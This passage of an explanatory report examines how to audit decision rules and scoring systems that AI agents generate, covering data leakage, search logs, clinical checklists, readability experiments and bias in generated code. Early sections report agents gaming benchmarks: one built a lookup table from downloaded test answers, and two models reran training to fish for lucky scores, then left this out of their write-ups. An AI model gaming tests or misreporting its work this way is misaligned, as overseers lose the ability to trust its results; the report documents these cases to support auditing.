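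In this example, an auditor may find the fault by noticing how heavily the model relies on one column. Reading the code would also have exposed the worst case that Hambardzumyan and colleagues found in their own agent's work. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent downloaded the original dataset, including the test answers, and built a table that matched each question to its answer. It used a language model only for questions missing from the table. It got a perfect score, compared with 0.78 for the best published method. On another task, three runs trained on examples that turned out to be the test set. In all, the agent beat the best published results on 11 of 20 tasks, but a manual audit found that it used clean methods on only six of those 11.

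Other leaks leave almost no trace in the artifact. *SemPipes* (2026) reports agent-built pipelines that joined the training and test tables before rescaling numbers or filling in blanks. If such a pipeline fills in a blank income with the average income, that average includes the test applicants. The artifact contains only the resulting number, such as 18,400, and an auditor cannot tell from it which applicants went into the average. The auditor could find the leak by reading the training code, or by recalculating the average from the training data alone and comparing the two numbers.

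Joint processing of this kind is common in code written for Kaggle, where the aim is to do well on one known test set, and language models may have learned it from that code. It is still unclear how often agents do it. *SemPipes* gives three examples for each of two systems, from a check it describes as superficial. A much better check was not possible because most benchmark developers had not published the agents' final code, and MLE-bench's developers had refused a request for the agents' logs.

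People make these mistakes too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage across 30 scientific fields. It argues that when software produces pipelines faster than anyone can review them, the tools should refuse to run a leaking step. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) instead describes a code-editor add-on that flags leaks in existing code and suggests corrections. Refusing to run the step is safer for faults that software can detect, such as joining the two tables, but it would probably not stop the model from using `repayment_plan`, because the software has no information about when caseworkers fill in that column.

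### What the search log can show

The search log records every candidate the system trained, with its code, settings, data and score. With a complete log, an auditor can count the candidates, see which cases decided the winner, and find out whether the system used the test data too early. The count alone allows a rough estimate of how inflated the winning score is. However, an external auditor may have no right to see the log, and even an insider may struggle to read it because it can be long. The setup in *MLExpert* (2026), for example, allows an agent up to 3,000 steps over 12 hours on a single task.

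Language models can do some of the reading. Luo and colleagues had a model look for four faults in AI-run research projects, and access to the logs and code improved its detection of leakage the most. Its accuracy on leakage rose from 45.5% with only the paper to 80% with the logs and code as well. With that access, it caught 83% of the leaking projects and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones. However, the researchers had planted the leaks in the code and logs, and half of the projects contained one. If only one project in ten had a leak, about 70% of the model's warnings would be false. The warnings would still help a person decide which logs to read first.

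*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives auditors a good reason to read the log rather than rely on the agent's own description of its work. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, asked two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The group compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of that method's gain after the researchers corrected for slower training and excluded improvements due only to chance. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

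Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a higher score. This is the same selection effect, but here the transcripts show that both models recognised it would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind those methods.

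According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups were not directly untrue. That makes them harder to check, because an auditor could confirm every sentence and still be misled by what was left out. In this case, the omissions were visible in the transcripts.

Luo and colleagues saw similar omissions when they tested whether two research systems peeked at test data. They gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test cases, so a method that did not peek should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked, but one reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. It had used a smaller sample of the data or made up new data, and it did not always disclose this in its papers.

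Fitting a model to benefits records is much easier than inventing a training technique, and an agent that can make real progress may have less reason to repeat training runs until one scores well by chance. But the office would still be asking the agent for the highest score it can get, so it should use the agent's documentation as a guide to the code and check its claims against other evidence. The system that launches the training runs should count them, since the agent may leave some out. The office should also keep the final test cases out of the agent's reach and calculate the score itself.

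If training involves chance, one final run is not enough to evaluate a model. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a forum post about agents that try to speed up the training of an image classifier, measures each solution by running it 200 times. Averaging 200 runs reduces random variation by a factor of about 14, so an agent gains almost nothing from one lucky run.

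## Scoring rules written by AI

People used scoring rules long before AI systems could write them. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) traces them to the sociologist Ernest Burgess. In the 1920s he gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points for their criminal history and background, and used the total to estimate their chance of succeeding on parole.

Medicine has many such rules. CHADS₂, for example, estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke. A doctor can add up the points without a computer, look up the risk (1.9% for 0 points, 18.2% for 6) and see what one more diagnosis would change. Lenders use points for similar reasons. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) quotes a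 credit-scoring handbook that calls the format attractive "because it's so easy to explain and use."

If every condition is worth one point, the scoring rule is a checklist that flags anyone who meets at least N of its M conditions.

### How well a score ranks people

The usual measure of a score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a random person with the outcome scores higher than a random person without it, with a tie counting as half:

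AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Suppose the benefits office has reviewed five applications. The two with errors scored 3 and 1, and the three without errors scored 1, 0 and 0. Pairing each application that has errors with each one that doesn't gives six pairs. The application with errors scored higher in five pairs and tied in one, so the AUROC is 5.5/6, or 0.92. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

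AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can't show whether the office flags too many people. It also can't show whether a score is calibrated, for example whether about 20% of the people with an estimated risk of 20% have the outcome. If the office halved every estimate, the AUROC would stay the same.

### Optimisers that choose the points

Experts chose the points for CHADS₂. The other traditional method is to fit a logistic regression to past cases and round its weights to whole numbers. Liu and colleagues give an example with weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding turns these into 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so three conditions disappear and the first counts no more than the second. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which is closer to the original, but there are infinitely many possible multipliers.

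Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, searches for whole-number points directly. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢsᵢ)) + C₀ × (number of conditions used)

where sᵢ is the score of person i, including a constant, and yᵢ is +1 if that person had the outcome and −1 if not. The first term is small when people with the outcome have high scores and the others have low ones. The second is a small charge for each condition. If the search runs to the end, it also produces a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other score within the same limits does better on this formula. The proof covers only the training data.

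The user can add other limits. For a score that predicts seizures in intensive care, doctors wanted at most four inputs and did not allow an earlier seizure to lower the estimated risk. The data came from 5,427 brain recordings at 41 hospitals. RiskSLIM's score had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with about 0.75 for the best rounded score that met all the requirements. A regression with 29 inputs and no such limits reached 0.84, so the doctors could see roughly how much their requirements lowered the AUROC.

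Small whole numbers also make a score easier to check. Ustun and Rudin show that a patient gets 2 or more points on the seizure score exactly when they have at least one of three brain-wave patterns, so a doctor can review that rule without doing any addition.

FasterRisk omits the certificate to save time. It runs on a laptop in minutes and returns a pool of scores that are almost equally good. Two of its scores for breast lesions have AUROCs of 0.853 and 0.859 on the same test cases and share four of their five conditions. The fifth condition subtracts 2 points for an oval shape in one score and adds 1 point for being 45 or older in the other. For a 50-year-old with an oval lesion and none of the other features, the first score gives a 22.8% risk of cancer and the second gives 34.6%. An auditor who receives only one of these scores should ask what else was in the pool and who chose this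 one.

### How AgentScore writes a checklist

RiskSLIM and FasterRisk choose among conditions prepared in advance, such as "age 60 or over", and don't create new ones, such as one based on the ratio of two blood tests. AgentScore, which Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) describe in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, uses a language model to create new conditions.

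The model can propose only certain kinds of condition:

- a threshold or a range for one measurement
- a category or a yes/no fact
- a ratio or difference of two measurements
- a minimum number of findings from a list
- a short combination with "and" or "or"
- a change over time, or a position relative to other patients

Even this small language allows about 7.6 trillion conditions for 50 variables. At a tenth of a second each, testing them all would take about 24,000 years. The model's job is to guess which ones are worth testing. It writes each proposal in a fixed format:

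```
{"type": "numeric_threshold", "feature": "heart_rate",
 "op": ">=", "threshold": 100}
```

AgentScore then builds the checklist in five steps:

1. A language model, GPT-5 in the main tests, reads the task description, the names of the variables and summary statistics. It proposes a few conditions at a time, for up to 100 rounds, and never sees a patient's record.
2. Ordinary code tests each condition on the patient data. It rejects any condition with an AUROC below 0.60 on its own, and any that overlaps too much with one it has already kept.
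3. In a separate call, a model judges whether the condition makes clinical sense. It can reject a condition but can't change it or add another.
4. A model picks up to six of the surviving conditions. Code measures the AUROC of this checklist on validation patients, the model revises its choice, and the code keeps the best version.
5. Code sets the threshold.

The numbers in steps 2 and 5 deserve an auditor's attention. For a yes/no condition, the AUROC formula reduces to

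AUROC = ½ (1 + t − f)

where t is the share of people with the outcome who meet the condition and f is the share of people without it who do. A minimum of 0.60 therefore requires a gap of at least 20 percentage points. Suppose a warning sign appears in 10% of the patients who die and in no survivors. It would be an extremely strong signal, but its AUROC is only 0.55, so the filter rejects it. AgentScore can miss rare dangers because of this filter even if the language model proposes them.

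The overlap test uses only patients with the outcome. It divides the number who meet both conditions by the number who meet at least one. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues give the limit as 0.9 in their text and 0.95 in their table of settings. They published their code, so an auditor can look up the value there.

To set the threshold, the code maximises Youden's J, which is the share of true cases that the checklist flags minus the share of other people that it flags. This implicitly decides how many extra false alarms are acceptable for each extra true case flagged. In the British cystic fibrosis data, 4.9% of cases were deaths, or about one death for every 19 other cases, so lowering the threshold raises J as long as it adds fewer than about 19 false alarms for each extra death it flags. A hospital might accept that ratio if a flag leads to a follow-up phone call, but not if it leads to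 a risky treatment. The software allows other objectives, so someone at the hospital should choose the objective deliberately.

The log of the model's queries may be fairly safe to share with an outside auditor. In a privacy test, an attacker who saw only the log did no better than chance at telling whether a particular patient was in the data. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that this result is not a formal guarantee of privacy.

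### Accuracy with and without the filters

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues tested AgentScore on eight hospital tasks, such as predicting deaths from heart failure and long stays in intensive care. Optimal Checklists, a rival method, also builds checklists but selects from a fixed set of conditions.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Decision tree, up to four questions deep | 0.73 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
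| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| RiskSLIM | 0.66 |
| Optimal Checklists | 0.62 |
| Language model without the filters or feedback | 0.59 |

The last row is the most useful for a checker because it shows that a language model writing a checklist straight from its general knowledge does only a little better than chance. Fluent medical wording is therefore weak evidence that a checklist works. That version dropped both the statistical tests and the feedback from them, so the difference of 0.12 can't be credited to the tests alone. Removing only the overlap test, or only the repeated revisions, lowered the average to 0.69.

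AgentScore's lead over the older optimisers is less certain. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM usually allow up to 5 points per condition, but the researchers limited both to −1, 0 or +1 to match AgentScore's format. This may have lowered their accuracy. Even so, at least one of FasterRisk, RiskSLIM and Optimal Checklists beat AgentScore on five of the eight tasks. When the researchers gave FasterRisk the conditions that AgentScore's language model had proposed, its average rose only from 0.68 to 0.69.

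The small gap between AgentScore and the decision tree matters more in practice. A hospital that uses AgentScore loses about 0.02 of AUROC on average but gets a rule that staff can apply from memory. That seems worthwhile for a rule used at the bedside, but probably not if a computer will do the calculation anyway.

### What 18 clinicians preferred

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also showed checklists from AgentScore and scores from FasterRisk to 18 clinicians in six countries. Each clinician compared four pairs. Across the 72 comparisons, the clinicians preferred AgentScore's version for deployment in 81%, found it easier to use at the bedside in 71%, and thought it closer to the reasoning in medical guidelines in 85%.

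This is good evidence that clinicians like short lists of one-point conditions, though it is weaker than the statistics make it look. The statistical test treats the 72 answers as independent, but they came from 18 people, half of whom gave the same answer on deployment all four times. The comparison may also have put FasterRisk at an unnecessary disadvantage. Some clinicians complained about weights such as +3 and +5, which the accuracy tests had not allowed, so the panel seems to have judged a more awkward version of FasterRisk than the one tested for accuracy.

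The clinicians' preferences don't show that the checklists are correct. The researchers told them to assume that both versions were equally accurate and didn't ask them to look for faults. A clinician could prefer a checklist for its layout and overlook a wrong threshold. Testing whether people notice such faults requires a different kind of experiment.

The clinicians seemed to want validation as well as readability. Their average trust in an AI-written score was 2.7 out of 5, but rose to 4.4 if the score had been validated on 50,000 patients from outside the original data.

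### Auditing the cystic fibrosis checklist

One of AgentScore's published checklists predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. Its measure of lung function is FEV₁, the amount of air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The checklist calls a patient high-risk at 2 points or more:

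| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Lung function has fallen at least 15% from its five-year best | 1 |
| Lung function is 50% or lower | 1 |
| Lung function is 30% or lower | 1 |
| At least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or at least 20 days at home | 1 |

Anyone with lung function of 30% or lower also meets the 50% condition, so this measurement alone is enough to reach the threshold. Four yes/no conditions would normally give 16 combinations, but this overlap makes four of them impossible. An auditor can list the other 12 by hand and find that the checklist flags eight. It flags a patient if lung function is 30% or lower, or if at least two of the other three conditions hold.

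This overlap is not necessarily a mistake. Ustun and Rudin's score for predicting rearrest gives one point for two or more earlier arrests and another for five or more, which is a simple way to make a serious record count double. But a reader who sees four conditions worth one point each may take them for four separate signs of danger, when three come from the same lung test.

AgentScore's overlap test removes near-duplicates, but it was not designed to check whether one condition implies another. Suppose 100 of the patients who died had lung function of 50% or lower, and 60 of those were at 30% or lower. Every patient who meets the second condition also meets the first, but the overlap is 60/100, or 0.6, well under either version of the limit.

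Missing values are a more serious problem. If a measurement is missing and can't be filled in reliably, AgentScore treats any condition that depends on it as not met. A patient with no current lung test can get a point only for antibiotics, so the checklist can never flag that patient. This default is the riskier choice for a rule meant to find people in danger, although Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues call it "conservative". The risk would be greatest if some patients had missed the test because they were too ill to take it.

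The wording also allows two readings of "15%". If a patient's lung function drops from 60% to 50%, it has fallen by 10 percentage points, or by 16.7% relative to the earlier value. The patient gets 1 point and no flag if the rule means percentage points, but 2 points and a flag if it means relative decline. The antibiotics condition also doesn't state the period over which to count the days. An auditor can find these ambiguities by reading the checklist, but needs the code to resolve them.

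Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues describe the checklist as a one-year mortality score in their text but as a three-year one in the table caption and appendix, so three years is probably right. The difference matters to a doctor deciding how urgently to refer someone for a lung transplant. The four conditions and every flag would look the same either way, so only the outcome column in the training data, or the code that created it, can settle the question.

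The checklist also needs validation outside Britain. When the researchers trained AgentScore on British patients and tested it on Canadian ones, its average AUROC was 0.60. It did better than the existing guidelines they compared it with, but the score still ranked a patient who died above one who survived only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The two groups may not be directly comparable, since 32% of the Canadian cases were deaths, compared with 4.9% of the British ones.

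### When a sicker patient loses a point

AgentScore's heart-failure checklist has a fault that is easier to miss. It has six conditions and a threshold of 3. One condition gives a point for creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a high value usually means that they are working badly. Take a patient who came in as an emergency and has a high level of urea, another waste product, but meets none of the remaining conditions:

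| | Creatinine 4.9 | Creatinine 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency or urgent admission | 1 | 1 |
| High urea | 1 | 1 |
| Creatinine between 1.5 and 5.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 |
| High risk? | Yes | No |

The checklist has stopped flagging the patient even though the patient's kidneys have got worse. This may reflect a pattern in the data, since patients with very high creatinine may already be on dialysis and getting closer care, but that would be a poor reason to treat a new patient as safer. The condition had passed both the statistical filter and the model's plausibility check. A simple repair is to remove the upper limit on creatinine and then retest the whole checklist, since the change could affect the best threshold.

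The kidney-injury checklist gives a point if creatinine is in the top quarter of values. To use it, a hospital must turn this into a fixed cutoff, which depends on which patients' values it uses. The training data also included measurements from up to 245 hours after admission. If some of these were taken after the injury had begun, the checklist may partly be detecting existing injuries, and its AUROC of 0.79 would overstate how well it warns of future ones. An auditor can't check this by reading the checklist alone and would need the time of each blood test.

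### A credit rubric that a model must fill in

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, use the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ten yes/no features, which they call a rubric. The same model then marks which features each case has, and a logistic regression fits a weight for each feature. In each further round, the model is given the cases the regression got wrong and the change in accuracy when each feature is removed. It then writes a revised rubric, and the system keeps it only if it scores better in cross-validation.

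One test used credit records of people with a home equity loan, a loan secured on their house. The final rubric included these features:

| Feature | Size of weight |
|---|---|
| Revolving debt burden above 40 | 0.652 |
| Fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts | 0.539 |
| At least two banks with a high debt ratio | 0.314 |
| Instalment debt burden above 85 | 0.050 |

The evolved rubric classified 69.0% of applicants correctly, compared with 50.7% when the same model judged applicants directly. In its direct judgments, the model labelled 81% of the test set as at risk, though only half were. Anyone with black-box access could find this bias by counting the model's answers, although Butler and colleagues present it as something that readable features reveal.

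Before revision, the rubric was right 65.3% of the time. Each test used about 100 applicants, so an improvement of 3.7 points could easily be due to chance. The paper also didn't compare the rubric with a regression or decision tree fitted directly to the numbers in the credit records. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the language model added anything that ordinary statistics would have missed.

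The printed rubric is also incomplete. It gives the size of each weight but not whether the weight is positive or negative, and it leaves out the regression's constant. A reader can see that revolving debt counts for more than instalment debt, but can't calculate the decision for any applicant. An auditor would need the full regression formula to check a refusal.

### Recorded facts and judged facts

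Each of the ten features in the credit rubric compares recorded numbers with fixed limits, so ten short lines of code could compute them exactly. Butler and colleagues' system instead turns each applicant's record into text and has the language model fill in all ten answers in one call. As with the scanned invoices, a fixed procedure then depends on how a model reads each case.

Even a small error rate adds up over ten answers. If the model gets each answer right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so roughly one applicant in four would be scored using at least one wrong answer. Butler and colleagues themselves warn that a badly calibrated model can corrupt transparent logic, and they recommend measuring the accuracy of the model's answers separately.

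For the credit rubric, the better solution is to replace the model with code. The lender should then refit the regression, because its weights were fitted using the model's answers, including any mistakes. The rubric would then be a fixed scoring rule like the benefits office's table, and a checker could test it without the model.

Code alone can't apply another rubric in the same study, which sorts online comments by emotion. One of its features is a rhetorical question, and another is sarcasm, shown by a negation before a positive word. Code could search for phrases such as "not great", but it couldn't reliably tell a sarcastic comment from a sincere one, so a model or a person has to judge each comment.

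An auditor of such a rubric can read and recalculate the weights, as in any scoring rule, but also has to check the model's answers. To do this, the auditor needs a sample of cases that people have labelled independently, and has to measure the model's errors for each feature and each group of people. If the model more often mistakes one group's way of writing for hostility, the rubric will disadvantage that group even though the rubric's wording and weights are the same for everyone. The auditor also has to repeat the measurement whenever the supplier updates the model, because the answers can change while the written rubric stays the same.

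## Whether people find faults by reading a rule

A careful reader could find several of the faults described so far, such as the upper limit on creatinine, without running any code. The same faults would be much harder to find in learned weights. This is the usual reason for expecting a generated rule to be easier to audit, and it rests on four premises:

- The rule is short and clear enough to read.
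- Someone who has read it can predict its outputs.
- Someone who can predict its outputs will notice when they are wrong.
- Reviewers really do read the rules, even when AI systems produce them quickly.

The last two are claims about how people behave, so they need evidence from experiments and from records of real reviews.

### Rudin's case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the strongest case for readable rules, though it predates the language models that now write them. It argues against using black boxes, which are models too complicated or too secret for people to inspect, in areas such as bail and medicine. It proposes banning their use for certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well.

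The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A search algorithm called CORELS produced a much shorter alternative, which checks its conditions in order:

| Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 and male | Arrest within two years |
| Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
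| More than three prior offences | Arrest within two years |
| Anyone else | No arrest |

On data from Broward County in Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. Rudin argues that simple and complex models often perform similarly when the data are a table of meaningful fields, and that readability can even improve accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. Rudin's team gained much more by interpreting its results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the records were produced.

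A readable rule also makes a surrogate model unnecessary. A surrogate that matches the black box's output 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and even one that always matches may use different inputs. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a surrogate's inputs for the black box's when it fitted a model containing race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depends on race. COMPAS may instead rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

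Short rules also lead to fewer clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge who can read a rule can see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges may not know this.

These arguments are convincing, but Rudin also predicts what readers would notice. A medical model had learned to rely on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identifies the equipment, not the illness. Rudin says nobody could have overlooked this in a readable model.

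The CORELS list gives some reason to doubt that people find faults by reading a rule. It is easy to see that the list treats young men and young women differently. It is harder to see that a woman with three prior offences gets "no arrest" at 20, "arrest" at 21 and "no arrest" again at 24 when only her age changes, because a reader has to invent such a person and apply the list to her at each age.

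### Predicting what a rule will do

According to Rudin, people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Most of the scoring rules in the previous section are within that limit. A typical CLIPPER program is close to or over it, because each of its rules can contain several conditions. The 80-line programs for patient notes and the average of 300 decision trees are far over it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people can predict the outputs of a model they can read. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, everyone who had a model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, and only the presentation of the model differed. Some people saw a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area), and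 others saw one with eight. In each group, some people could also see the formula's coefficients, the amount each input added to the price.

Each person practiced on 10 apartments, seeing their real prices, and then guessed what the model would predict for 12 new ones. People who could see the two-input formula guessed most accurately. People who could see all eight coefficients guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw none. A second experiment gave the same result.

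Eight coefficients are within Rudin's limit, so the limit seems too generous for a formula that people must work out in their heads. An auditor with white-box access can more easily run the rule and look at the answer. Predicting outputs unaided matters mainly for rules that staff apply by hand.

### Catching a large mistake

The experiments also tested whether people who see the formula catch its mistakes. The last two apartments in the first experiment were unusual. One, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. A sensible person should have estimated a price much lower than the model's prediction.

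People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the conditions:

| Experiment | People | Change in the set-up | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before seeing the model | No significant difference |
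| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The effect is modest. The test statistics imply a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment, and between 0.3 and 0.4 in the second and among participants in the fourth who were not warned. For the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms and one bedroom, people who saw the coefficients did not differ significantly in the size of their corrections, but their final price estimates were less accurate. People who had no model made more accurate estimates than any group that had one.

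Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients overloaded people with information, so they paid less attention to the apartment itself. The third experiment fits this explanation, because people studied each apartment before they saw the model. Making their own estimate first may also have kept them from moving too close to the model's price.

A more recent experiment on forecasting bicycle demand was slightly more favorable to readable models. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see how the model worked made smaller errors on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.090). The finding doesn't contradict the apartment results, since it concerns average error and not the correction of rare, large mistakes.

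The best objection to the apartment experiments is that they did not test auditing. The participants were members of the public using a model to price apartments, and nobody asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers came much closer to auditing it when they saw the large coefficient for bathrooms, realised that it would give absurd prices for small apartments with many bathrooms, and built a test case around it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

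So reading a rule probably helps someone who uses it to design difficult cases, but does little for someone who only sees it while working through ordinary ones. The benefits office should not rely on caseworkers to catch bad flags just because the rule is on their screens. It would do better to have them assess each file before they see the flag, or to have the software highlight unusual files.

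### Faults that only an expert can see

Some faults are invisible to a reader who does not know the field. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests with five short Python functions, each of which broke a convention that a reader could not infer from the code alone. One function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached both its flying-hour limit and its flight-cycle limit, but the convention is to schedule it when the plane reaches either one. Another applied a flat tax rate where the law uses brackets.

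AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these faults, depending on how obscure the convention was. The spread was similar for a panel of four models from three developers, so adding models from other developers did not remove it. Five functions are too few for a reliable average, but the reason for the failures is clear. The maintenance function looks correct with "and", so a reviewer has to know, or have in writing, that the word should be "or".

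Likewise, a reader of the benefits rule who finds `missed_deadlines > 2` in the code has no reason to object unless the office has also written down that two missed deadlines are enough. A written specification is therefore useful both for reading the code and for the machine-checked proofs that can sometimes replace reading.

### How much code people still read

Finding faults by reading depends on someone doing the reading. AI systems already write at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company statements collected by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They measured how people review AI-written code in leading open-source AI projects, using data up to June 2026.

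People reviewed AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The review rate was below 30% for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Review comments per 1,000 lines of code had dropped to 36% of their early-2024 rate.

Reviewers may leave fewer comments because the code has improved, or because they read it closely and find nothing to add. But some developers say they have stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became worse at reading and debugging code, so developers may also be losing the skill they need for review.

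These figures apply only partly to decision rules. A benefits office with a single three-line rule can easily read it, and should. The problem is more serious for an organisation that regenerates its rules every week, or whose harness adds new ones each round.

AI reviewers could take over some of the reading. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reviewed code changes with known bugs. Its five most important findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change went into the main code, and 64.2% of the bugs found only afterwards. The second figure is more impressive because human reviewers had missed those bugs.

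The reported total for people and the model together, 82.1%, equals the average of 100% and 64.2%, so it seems to credit people with every bug in the first group and none in the second. It doesn't measure how well people review. Both groups also leave out bugs that nobody has found yet, and a wrong threshold in a benefits rule could go unnoticed for years.

Bodkin and colleagues propose checking the readers as well as the code. An auditor would pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who could not use AI to form their answers. If nobody could explain an important part, releases that depend on it would stop until someone could. The auditor does not have to question everyone. If a share f of the work would fail, the chance that n random interviews expose at least one failure is

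1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f is 25%, 17 interviews give a 99% chance. If f is 5%, the same chance takes 90 interviews. Passing such an interview shows that somebody understands the rule, which is necessary for a good review but not enough. An official could explain the address condition perfectly without ever having thought about whom it affects.

### Searching the code for discrimination

Discrimination is a good test of what reading can achieve, because researchers have measured how often it appears in generated rules and have automated part of the search for it. A common definition, used in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), is that a fair function gives the same result for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender:

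f(other facts, male) = f(other facts, female)

In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 11 language models to write functions that score people for jobs, college places or medical treatment. Each prompt contained an example function that used only relevant facts, followed by a request for a similar one. The request listed the facts available about each person, including sensitive ones such as gender, race or parents' income. The tasks covered 540 occupations, 320 college subjects and 95 treatments.

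A program then searched the generated code for conditions like this one:

```
if applicant.gender == "male":
    score += 1
```

This static check analyses the code without running it. It looks for a sensitive attribute in any condition that changes the score, and extracts the points each group gains or loses. Its results matched those of human annotators 96% of the time.

The models showed fairly little bias on gender and race, which earlier research had studied most. They showed more bias on age in hiring and on family background in admissions. Most favoured college applicants whose parents had a PhD and a high income.

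Du and colleagues combine two measures into a score:

FairScore = R + E − R × E

R is the share of responses that leave out sensitive attributes, and E measures how evenly the remaining responses treat different groups. GPT-4o scored 0.86, where 1 is the best possible score. But a model that used sensitive attributes in 40% of its functions would still score 0.96 if E were 0.9.

The models were more biased when they wrote test cases than when they wrote functions. When they wrote a test case for someone at high risk of HIV, they often made the person a Black man. An office that has one model write both the rule and its tests should not treat the tests as an independent check.

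### Whether reasoning makes the rules fairer

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied FairCoder's tasks and static check to nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Of the functions written without reasoning, 64% gave different groups different points, compared with 40% of those written with reasoning. Medical treatment was the worst area in both cases, at 81% and 54%.

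The average hides large differences between models. Qwen3-32B went from 56% to 7%, while its smaller relative Qwen3-8B got slightly worse, from 60% to 64%. There is also a less welcome pattern in the results. Sun and colleagues scored the quality of the code with PyLint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style. The four models with the largest falls in bias were also the four whose code quality fell sharply:

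| Models | Biased without reasoning | Biased with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Four whose quality score fell by 24% or more | 68% | 21% |
| Five whose quality score rose, or fell by about 6% at most | 61% | 56% |

The static check counts only the conditions it finds, so a function too broken or incomplete to contain a scoring condition could pass as unbiased. Some of the fall from 64% to 40% may come from worse code rather than fairer rules, although Qwen3-32B's 7% is low enough that broken code seems unlikely to explain all of it.

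An auditor who reads only a model's reasoning, and not its code, can be wrongly reassured. In one case, a model asked to score applicants for a teaching course wrote that it should be "cautious about bias", then wrote a function that gave a point to anyone who was male or from a minority.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that detects biased reasoning and has another model rewrite it before the code is generated. On FairCoder's tasks, the tool cut the share of biased functions from 56% to 9%. On 32 tasks from a different collection, which included allocating public benefits, the share fell only from 60% to 54%. The benefits office's result would be closer to the second.

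### When the model can choose its inputs

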